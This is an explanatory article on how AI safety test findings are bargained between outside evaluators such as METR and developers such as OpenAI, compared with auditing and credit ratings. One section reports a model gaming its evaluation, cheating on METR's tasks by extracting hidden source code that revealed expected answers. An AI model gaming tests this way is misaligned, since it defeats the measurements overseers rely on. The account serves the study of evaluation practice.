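# How AI safety test results are negotiated between evaluators and developers

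## Who tests AI models, and what makes a finding negotiated

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. For example, they test whether a model could break into computer networks, carry out long technical projects on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. Several developers have also set thresholds, levels of ability or risk at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A result near a threshold can therefore be expensive for the developer. Developers run most of these tests themselves and report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model.

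Since 2023 some developers have also let outsiders test their models. An outside assessor can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. The assessor usually signs a confidentiality agreement and often needs the developer's approval to publish its findings. A published finding may therefore be a negotiated result, meaning that the assessor and the developer partly settled its content by bargaining. Bargaining can make a finding more accurate, because the developer knows its own model and can catch mistakes, but it can also make the finding milder than the evidence warrants.

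Nonprofits do much of the published testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which runs on donations, measures the length of the tasks a model can finish unaided. Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to its *Governance* page, it also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside assessors. Apollo Research (2024), which calls itself an evaluation organisation, looks for models that only appear to share their developers' aims. Specialist firms, such as Pattern Labs, have narrower expertise. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Pattern Labs tested the hacking abilities of its o3 model in 2025. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States also tested o3.

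### One test, from invitation to release

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note on the terms METR had worked under. OpenAI could affect the result at almost every stage.

In the first stage, the developer decides which outside testers to invite, if any. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside testing of its model before release. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. This is slightly overstated, since METR has tested several Chinese models without their developers' involvement, but it could do so only because those models were already public.

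*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with assessors. An assessor may publish research from its work after submitting the text to OpenAI and getting written approval. The agreements define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. One excerpt exempts results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available, so an assessor can repeat its tests after release and publish those results freely. OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation that does not depend on what they find. METR takes no payment but accepts access and free tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model), according to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Contract terms can be negotiated, and the law firm Neal &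 Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating agreements with four developers for a different exercise early in 2026.

An evaluator's access limits what it can discover. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. A tester who sees only the public product may end up measuring how often the model refuses, and learn little about what it could do if it didn't. Time and query limits also matter. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before the o3 release was more than two weeks, short of the three-week option on the form, and that it capped the number of queries.

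METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost no usable number, even though testing seems to be the part of the process a developer can influence least. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and 71 hours if it excluded them, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

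METR called none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Part of the evidence therefore came from the company being judged, though the conclusion may well be right. The same thing had happened in November 2025, when METR assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That assessment relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR disclosed that it had not verified these assurances.

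Next the assessor writes a draft and the developer comments on it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that the two sides had an informal understanding that the review was to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and that the review led it to change no conclusions, takeaways or tone. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR also said readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

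METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 gives some idea of what such a review removes. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on August 1, 2025, six days before the date of the public evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what was removed from the public text: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. Sato, too, said that the removals didn't affect the conclusions or tone.

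The assessor may publish the findings in its own report, as METR did, or the developer may describe the work in its system card, where the developer controls the text. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it prints excerpts that the two sides have agreed on or written together, and that it has "the final say" over the content. Sometimes it writes its own summary instead and shows it to the assessor before release.

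The developer alone decides whether to release a model. OpenAI says outside assessments help inform that decision, and nothing in the contract excerpts gives an assessor a veto. Timing also often limits an assessor's influence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside assessors often received the final version of a model shortly before the public did. A worrying result at that point threatens the launch date, which gives the developer a strong reason to dispute it.

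### From the 2023 pilots to 2026

Outside testing of this kind began in early 2023, when the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, ran two small exercises, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team had early versions of GPT-4, but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. Many people came to think of these exercises as audits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) corrected this impression, explaining that all the work was under non-disclosure agreements, that METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release. METR preferred to call the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations.

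Little followed for more than a year. On METR's dated list of its evaluations, the next entry after March 2023 is GPT-4o in August 2024, with only two more that year. The list leaves out work by other assessors, and Google, for one, gave outside groups some weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. But METR was among the best-known evaluators, so the gap still suggests that little outside testing took place.

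Evaluations became more frequent in 2025. METR's list has nine for that year, six in partnership with a developer and three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, with no company involvement. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading developers, described the field as "relatively nascent", with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure work. In December the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which independent assessors should operate.

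By 2026 the debate had moved from whether outsiders should test AI models to the terms on which they do so. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a METR pilot that examined the risks of AI agents working inside the companies. Under their agreements, the companies had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with outside testers in varied ways, so a developer can now earn some public credit by letting outsiders test its models. More than a hundred researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September letter asking for full editorial control, protection from retaliation and narrow, time-limited redaction. In November OpenAI's *Our first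 phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors.

### Softening and error correction

A developer who reads a draft will usually ask for changes, and many of those changes should be made. A change is error correction if the assessor makes it because the developer has shown that a fact or method was wrong. It is softening if it makes a finding milder, narrower or vaguer without new evidence to justify it, though outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart.

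One way to separate them is to ask whether the assessor would have published the same words if the developer had no power over it. Power here means control over access, money, permission to publish and future invitations. It does not include knowledge. Applying the test means imagining that the same comment, with the same supporting evidence, came from a stranger with no say in the assessor's future.

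Suppose a draft reports that a model solved 19 of 40 hacking tasks. The developer's engineers notice that a wrong setting let the model read the answer files during the test. The assessor confirms the error, fixes the setting and reruns the tasks, and this time the model solves 12. The published finding is much more favorable to the developer, but it wasn't negotiated, because any competent assessor would have made the same change if a stranger had pointed out the error.

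Suppose the draft concludes that the model is "likely" to give a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the developer's lawyers ask for "possible" without supplying any data. The change would remove most of the warning, because readers expect something "likely" to happen, while "possible" rules out almost nothing. The edit is softening if the assessor would have refused the same request from a stranger but agrees because it wants access to the next model. The same edit is a correction if the lawyers instead point out that only four novices took part in the trial, and the assessor agrees that "likely" was too strong for so small a sample. The difference lies in the reason for the change, which readers of the final report seldom see.

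The test's second weakness is that it judges edits one at a time. A developer has much more incentive to look for mistakes that make its model look dangerous than to report mistakes that make it look safe. Even if each correction is sound, the finished report could still lean in the developer's favour. One partial remedy is to publish what changed. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (a developer's own written argument about how much risk its models pose), it released both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

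Comparing drafts cannot reveal criticisms that the assessor chose not to write down. The frankest account of such omissions is in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the product of the four-company pilot. METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, either for accuracy or to add information. As described, those edits are error correction, but METR also wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its judgement calls. It had sometimes held back a criticism of a company when it could not firmly defend the point and the point mattered little to its main conclusions. An assessor with nothing to lose might also drop a claim it could not defend, but it is less clear that it would drop one merely for being peripheral. METR mentions these omissions alongside its need for good relations,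 which suggests that the relationship carried some weight. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admits some influence at the margins. The GPT-5.6 Sol case does not show even that much, since OpenAI had the opportunity to soften the findings but METR says that none of them changed.

### Four older fields

AI testing can fairly be compared with credit ratings, company audits, drug approvals and bank stress tests, because in each the assessor depends on the party it judges. Bond issuers commonly pay the agencies that rate them, and companies pay their own auditors. Drug makers run the trials on which regulators rule, and bank supervisors estimate whether a bank would survive a severe downturn largely from data the bank supplies. The verdict matters a great deal to the party being assessed, which often gets to argue its case before the verdict is final. The differences from AI testing are large,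 though. Auditors work to settled standards, whereas the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that tests of advanced models' abilities had no technical standards and that results were hard to compare. This leaves more room for honest disagreement, and for softening that looks like it. A drug regulator can refuse approval and a bank supervisor can demand documents, while a nonprofit like METR has only the rights in its contract. Rating agencies also lack such powers, so they are the closer match here. In the older fields, events eventually expose many of the errors, as when a highly rated bond defaults, a company restates its accounts, patients fall ill, or a bank that passed its test collapses. A finding that a model poses little risk of catastrophe can look correct for years whether or not it was sound, and a finding of danger may lead the developer to add safeguards, so that nobody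 learns what would have happened without them. The older fields can therefore show how softening works, but not how common it is in AI testing, where the small number of proven cases is only weak evidence that it is rare.

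## Why an assessor gives ground: a bargaining model

Economists began to model this kind of bargain in the 1980s, mostly between companies and their auditors. A company can replace its auditor, so the auditor has something to lose by being difficult. Their models differ on how much this matters because they rest on different assumptions about what the auditor stands to lose and what it knows.

### Future fees, collusion and joint accounts

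Linda DeAngelo's 1981 model starts from the cost of learning a client's books, which makes the first audit more expensive than later ones (summarised in Simunic and Stein, 1986, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*). Suppose the first audit costs the auditor $120,000 and each later annual audit costs $80,000. A rival would have to start from scratch, so the sitting auditor can charge more than $80,000 without losing the client. Audit firms foresee this profit and compete for it by bidding below cost in the first year, a practice known as low-balling. After that, the auditor expects a stream of profit from the client, which it forfeits if the client leaves. This gives the client leverage in any argument about the accounts.

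DeAngelo's conclusion was more favorable to auditors than this suggests. An auditor that bends the rules for one client may lose its other clients if the public finds out, so the profits it expects from them act as a "collateral bond" against misconduct. A large firm with many clients has more at stake than a small one and should be more independent.

The evidence for low-balling has since weakened. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, surveyed 34 recent studies, of which 27 reported a discount in an auditor's first year. But a new auditor usually takes over partway through the year, and American companies have to disclose only what they paid the new one, so the first-year fee looks artificially low. After correcting for this in a sample with 3,102 first-year audits, Barua and colleagues found that the average company paid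 more in the first year and that discounts were not linked to poor audits. They also reject the regulators' argument that an auditor goes easy on a client to recoup its early losses, because those losses are gone whatever the auditor does next and should not affect a rational firm. DeAngelo's main point still holds, because an auditor that expects to profit from a client next year has a reason to keep it, whatever it charged at the start.

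An assessor that takes no fee, such as METR, can be in a similar position, because it exists to test advanced models and needs access to the next one. DeAngelo's safeguard is also weaker here, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and an assessor that lost one of them would lose a large share of its work. Its safeguard is instead its reputation with donors, governments and the public, which could suffer if it softened a report and this came to light.

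DeAngelo's auditor yields to pressure from a client, whereas *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) considers an outright deal between a supervisor and the party supervised. In the model, a principal owns the organisation, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. Output depends on the agent's effort and on conditions that the principal can't see. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of those conditions, and can hide it but not forge it. An agent who made little effort because conditions were favourable wants the proof hidden, and can offer the supervisor something in return. To prevent this, the principal has to reward the supervisor for producing evidence or reduce what the agent gains from hiding it, and both are costly. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and the flow of information.

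The cost of collusion depends on whether anyone can verify the supervisor's report. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, showed that if the supervisor monitors effort and reports "hard", or verifiable, information, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing. Tirole argued that if nobody can verify the reports, the principal can make no use of them. AI testing produces both kinds of evidence. A transcript in which a model extracts hidden source code is fairly hard. A judgement that the model is "likely" to help a novice make a pathogen is much softer, and so easier to trade away. Tirole's remedies also require a principal who sets the terms for both the supervisor and the party being supervised. The public relies on AI evaluations but has no contract with the assessor, whereas the developer usually does.

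*Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations* (Antle and Nalebuff, 1991) models audited accounts as the joint product of an auditor and a client who negotiate over the figures. It assumes that the auditor loses as much by overstating a company's finances as by understating them. In this model the final report is never conservative, even though auditors have a reputation for preferring to err on the low side. This result does not depend on misconduct. The intuition is that a client who knows the business better than the auditor will dispute a figure that is too low but keep quiet about one that is too high, so negotiation corrects only the errors that hurt the client. The assumption of equal losses is open to question, since investors rarely sue over understated profits, and McCracken (2002), in *An Extension of Anile and Nallebuff's Conservatism and Auditor‐Client Negotiations*, reworked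 the model with unequal losses.

In AI testing the direction is reversed, because the developer disputes risk estimates that are too high. Even if an assessor makes only well-founded corrections, its finding can end up too mild because nobody pointed out the errors that understated the risk. An assessor that expects this can set its draft estimate high to leave room for the developer's objections. Edits that all favour the developer are therefore weak evidence that the assessor softened its finding, since the draft may have allowed for them.

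### Four outcomes from one honest score

The following example and its numbers were invented for this reference. An assessor has tested a model and believes it deserves a risk score of 8. The developer wants a reported score of 4. The report appears only if both agree on the text. If the assessor softens its finding by *x* points, the reported score is 8 − *x*.

The assessor loses an expected *cx* in reputation by softening its report, where *c* is high if readers are likely to discover the softening and care about it. A deal gives the assessor continued access, worth 4, so it gains 4 − *cx* compared with walking away. The developer loses 4 − *x* if the report is published, which is the gap between the score it gets and the score it wanted. It loses *W* if no report appears, perhaps because customers or officials start asking questions. Its gain from a deal is the difference between these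 losses, *W* − 4 + *x*.

The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a standard prediction of where two such parties will settle. They choose the *x* that maximises the product of their gains:

(4 − *cx*) × (*W* − 4 + *x*), where *x* is at least 0 and neither side is worse off than without a deal.

The assessor will soften by at most 4/*c* points, because beyond that the damage to its reputation outweighs the value of access. The developer insists on at least 4 − *W* points, because with less it would prefer no report. If the developer's minimum is above the assessor's maximum, they can't reach an agreement. Otherwise, the solution is halfway between the two limits, or zero if the halfway point is negative.

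| Developer's walk-away cost (*W*) | Assessor's reputation cost per point (*c*) | Least softening the developer will accept | Most softening the assessor will bear | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8 | −1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | No report |

A minimum of −1 means the developer would accept a score of 9, one point harsher than the honest score, rather than have no report.

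When *W* is 3 and *c* is 2, the assessor gives up a point and a half, and both sides are better off than if they had walked away. If the developer would lose more by walking away, the score rises to 7.5. If softening would also hurt the assessor a great deal, the assessor reports the honest score of 8. But that same strict assessor gets nothing published when the developer would lose only 3 by walking away, because the developer wants at least one point off and the assessor will concede at most half a point.

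If nothing compels the developer to complete the process, making assessors stricter can therefore lead to no report instead of a more honest one. With *W* at 3, raising *c* from 2 to 4 lifts the published score from 6.5 to 7. Raising it further means no report is published, because the developer won't accept a score above 7 from any assessor. Making the assessor less dependent on access has the same effect. If access were worth only 1 to the assessor instead of 4, it would concede at most half a point even with *c* at 2, and again there would be no report. Once *W* reaches 4, the developer prefers an honest report to none, so a deal is always possible, though the assessor may still soften the report. With *W* at 5, the score reaches 8 only when *c* is at least 4.

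A developer has a low *W* if it can leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. A legal duty to publish would raise *W*, and outside checks on assessors would raise *c*.

Whether silence is worse than a softened report depends on whether readers know that a test took place. Someone who reads a softened score of 6.5 underrates the danger but at least learns that the score isn't 4. If no report appears, readers who know about the test may suspect the worst, and their suspicion makes walking away worse for the developer. Readers who never hear of the test can't draw that conclusion.

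The example also assumes that both sides know the honest score is 8. Real developers often sincerely believe that the risk is lower, so some changes to a draft will come from persuasion, which may be justified. An outsider also cannot infer the bargain from the published finding. METR says that OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol changed no conclusions. This is consistent with the third row of the table, but equally consistent with OpenAI having been content with the findings from the start.

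### Bias without a bargain

An assessor can also reach a mild finding without conceding anything. After the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the main problem in auditing was unconscious bias, not fraud. Bookkeeping often calls for judgement, and auditors work closely with their clients, so even an honest auditor can unintentionally distort the numbers.

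Their evidence included an experiment later described in full in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). The researchers gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time, and the second 21 percent. Nobody's income depended on the answers. The conditions should also have encouraged caution, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and the participants had all recently come from Arthur Andersen. The effect was still modest, as both groups rejected the accounts most of the time, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference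 between the groups was not statistically significant.

A second experiment tested whether people could put such a bias aside when they had a reason to. It put 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. All four read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their principals, the agents privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to the valuation by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimate by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

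The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their principal's gains, and some the prospect of future business. The payment method made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates. In a third experiment, every agent received the same fixed fee, and their estimates still leaned towards their own side. A policy of refusing developers' money, like METR's, may therefore not remove this kind of bias. But the agents in these two experiments had begun as advocates for a buyer or seller, which no AI assessor is supposed to be. The experiment with auditors is a closer comparison, and its effect was smaller.

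Small concessions might grow over several years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this moral seduction and describe how it might happen. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are working together to cover it up. This sequence is a hypothesis, not a record of a particular case. It suggests that in AI testing, an assessor's first decision about borderline evidence matters more than it seems to at the time, because the assessor may later have to justify it when judging a more capable model.

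The 2006 paper also cites evidence that people are more willing to accept a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. That would be a reason for assessors to write their own findings instead of approving a developer's summary. But the experiment with auditors does not support this. Half of the auditors judged the company's proposed accounts before working out the right treatment and half did so afterwards, and the order made no significant difference.

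Unconscious bias changes what the bargaining example predicts. Suppose a friendly working relationship has already moved the assessor's own estimate from 8 to 7. With *W* at 5 and *c* at 8, the assessor now reports 7, and both sides consider the report completely candid. A larger reputational penalty would not restore the lost point, because the assessor doesn't know it has conceded anything. It could truthfully say that it would have published the same words even if the developer had no power over it. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. Eliminating them completely would be hard in AI testing, since even an unpaid assessor depends on the developer for access.

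### When reputation and dialogue work

Defenders of the auditing profession have long replied that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. The best evidence for this is *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000), which one of its authors sent that year to the same commission while it was considering a ban on selling consulting services to audit clients. The paper examined 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow, all audited by the largest accounting firms. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive the next year has to say so in a "going concern" report, and can lose the client as a result. The larger a client was relative to the local office's other clients, the more likely it was to receive this warning, which is the opposite of what we would expect if auditors gave in to financial pressure. Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the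 fact that a failed audit of a prominent company would do more damage to the auditor's reputation and carry a greater risk of a lawsuit.

Other findings suggest the same thing. Lennox (1999), in *Are large auditors more accurate than small auditors?*, found that large auditors' reports signalled financial distress more accurately, as DeAngelo's argument predicts. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* reports that the sitting auditor's work improved when rivals were bidding for the client, judging by how often the client later had to correct its accounts. One might have expected an auditor afraid of being replaced to placate the managers instead.

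Reputation did not prevent the Enron scandal, which broke the year after that submission. Arthur Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but as Moore and colleagues recount in the 2006 paper, the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Andersen then went out of business, but this penalty came too late to protect anyone who had relied on the audits. Moore and colleagues doubt that distant and uncertain penalties can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client. They add that an individual auditor's career may depend on one client even when the firm's survival doesn't.

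These results can be reconciled. A going-concern opinion covers the next twelve months, so an auditor who wrongly reassures investors may soon be exposed. A result that holds on average across thousands of companies also allows for a few disastrous exceptions. Reputation seems to discipline assessors best when errors surface quickly, outsiders can trace them to the assessor, and no single client is indispensable. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) emphasizes the last condition and treats fee income spread across many clients as the key private incentive for good audits. Concern for reputation does little to correct a bias that the assessor can't see in itself, unless it leads the assessor to let someone less involved check the work.

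Dialogue with the developer is most likely to improve an assessment's accuracy when the developer supports its objections with evidence the assessor can check, and when the assessor can reject those objections and publish anyway. If the assessor needs the developer's consent to publish, a weak objection may succeed simply because the developer made it.

An assessor's concern for its reputation protects some AI findings much better than others. Once a model is on public sale, other researchers can rerun a capability test, and an assessor that had skewed the score would risk exposure within weeks. They can't easily repeat a judgement that rests on the model's private reasoning or the company's own assurances, so an assessor that skews one risks its reputation much less.

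## Choosing and paying the assessor

How much an assessor loses by standing firm depends largely on who chose it and who pays it. Credit ratings provide the longest record of both effects. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower, called the issuer, is to repay a debt, from AAA at the top to D for default. Many pension funds can hold only bonds above a certain grade, and banks and insurers must keep more capital against lower-rated bonds. A slightly better grade can therefore save the issuer a lot of money.

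Investors once paid for credit ratings by subscription, but the main agencies switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites one explanation, that photocopying had become cheap enough for subscribers to share ratings with people who hadn't paid. By 2008 Standard & Poor's (S&P) was charging companies up to 0.0425 percent of the sum borrowed, or as much as $212,500 on a $500 million bond, and it would consider other terms for frequent issuers.

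### How an issuer gets its rating

Negotiation matters most for complicated products such as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, which protects the ones above it, and most of the money is usually in a top tranche rated AAA. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) describes how banks obtained these ratings.

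The bank sent an outline of the deal to the rating agency's business manager, who passed it to the analysts for a preliminary view. If the agency took the job, the bank supplied more detail, though it often hadn't yet bought all the assets and the analysts had to work from a projection. The two sides might then debate the assumptions. The agencies gave away their rating software, so the bank often knew the probable rating before it asked. A committee at the agency made the final decision, and an issuer that disliked it could appeal, typically by offering new information. If they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. It had good reason to keep trying, because the sale documents usually made certain minimum grades a condition of the sale.

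### Shopping among honest raters

An issuer with several agencies to choose from can get an inflated grade even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 10, on a scale where higher is safer. Three agencies study it honestly but imperfectly, and each is equally likely to arrive at 9, 10 or 11. The issuer asks all three for a preliminary view, then pays only the most generous one to publish. The chance that at least one arrives at 11 is about 70 percent, and the score investors see averages 10.67, although each agency is right on average.

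The bias grows as the agencies disagree more. If each is equally likely to give 7, 10 or 13, the published score averages 12. This is one reason to expect more shopping for complicated securities, on which honest analysts differ more. Investors could subtract the bias if they knew the issuer had collected three scores, but when they see only one, they can't tell how many others the issuer discarded.

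Economists distinguish this kind of rating shopping, in which no agency changes a finding, from catering, in which an agency softens its finding by raising its own score to win the business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares the two explanations for CDOs. Tranches with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one. Shopping alone would have made the tranches with two AAA ratings safer, since the bank had not needed to hide a bad opinion. The agencies also raised their ratings further above their own models' results when their competitor was using more lenient assumptions, which looks like catering.

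Issuers of ordinary corporate bonds have little room to shop for ratings. Becker and Milbourn point out that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, and can do so because companies publish their accounts. But the issuer of a CDO could block an unwanted rating by withholding the information needed to produce it.

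### What happened once issuers paid

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to isolate the effect of the fee. It compares the two agencies' grades for the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

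S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that issuers' bargaining power was responsible. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than agencies paid by investors. The higher grades may instead have reflected better information, since an issuer that pays will also share private facts about its business. The two explanations are hard to separate because private information would be most useful for the weaker bonds, whose issuers also most wanted a better grade.

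The innocent explanation is much harder to defend for CDOs. Griffin and Tang obtained one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency's model simulated losses on each pool and calculated the largest share of the deal that could qualify as AAA. The agency rated a larger share AAA than the model allowed in 84 percent of cases, and on average it added 12.1 percentage points. It raised the AAA share from 42.6 percent to 69.4 percent in the fifth of CDOs with the smallest share according to the model, and added almost nothing in the fifth with the largest.

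An adjustment like this could be legitimate if the model had missed something, such as insurance on the deal or an experienced manager. Griffin and Tang checked these and other features and found that they did not explain the pattern. CDOs with larger adjustments also later had more downgrades, the reverse of what we would expect if analysts had been correcting the model's errors. The agency also used a looser default standard than the one it advertised. Griffin and Tang estimate that if it had followed both its model and its advertised standard, the tranches it rated AAA would on average have received BBB, near the bottom of the range that cautious investors may buy.

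The data do not show why the analysts made each adjustment. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that the company had compromised its standards to please issuers. This seemed correct to Griffin and Tang, because the commission had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published better evidence of pressure in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). In 2004 an S&P employee wrote to colleagues about a meeting to discuss changing the criteria for some CDOs because of the threat of losing deals. A UBS banker who had heard that S&P's grades would be several steps below Moody's warned S&P that the bank might have to use only Moody's and Fitch, the third large agency. Richard Michalek, a former Moody's analyst, told the investigators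 that managers had said he was not welcome on certain banks' deals. The evidence shows that banks used their freedom to choose an agency as a threat and that analysts knew it, but it doesn't prove that any particular grade was wrong.

### Competition and reputation

Becker and Milbourn found that more competition was associated with worse credit ratings, although regulators had long hoped it would improve them. They studied the growth of Fitch, which issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In industries where Fitch had gained more ground, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades matched bond prices less well. Where Fitch's share was low, companies in S&P's lower, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies in its higher grades, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was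 high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies maintain a good reputation because they expect it to bring future profits, and that a new rival weakens this incentive by reducing those profits.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share of the same market and the level of ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, so the dispute is partly about which statistical correction is right. In an earlier study covering 1997 to 2002, Covitz and Harrison found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P.

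The claim that agencies inflated the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds is therefore contested, and even the estimate from the 1970s is small. For CDOs, the inflation was large. Anyone could compare a corporate bond's rating with the company's accounts and a second agency's opinion, but few outsiders could examine the assets inside a CDO. As with auditors, concern for reputation seems to have restrained agencies most where other people could check their ratings.

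### Would a different payer help?

An obvious remedy is to have investors pay for ratings again, as they do at the Egan-Jones Rating Company. Xia (2014) studied companies already rated by S&P, which issuers pay. After Egan-Jones began covering them too, S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk and its rating changes became more informative. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, managers also disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their companies.

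But investors have their own reasons to want a generous grade. An insurer earns a higher return on a risky bond, and a good grade lets it hold less capital against that bond. American insurance regulators accept Egan-Jones ratings for this purpose. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones gave more favourable grades to bonds with higher yields, and that the link was stronger for the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the remark that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high grades and investors who already own a bond don't want a downgrade.

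An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found the same kind of bias among people who rated companies for an investor. Their ratings shifted with the position the client held, but less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. In the most direct comparison, Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate corporate ratings. Of two agencies paid by issuers, S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

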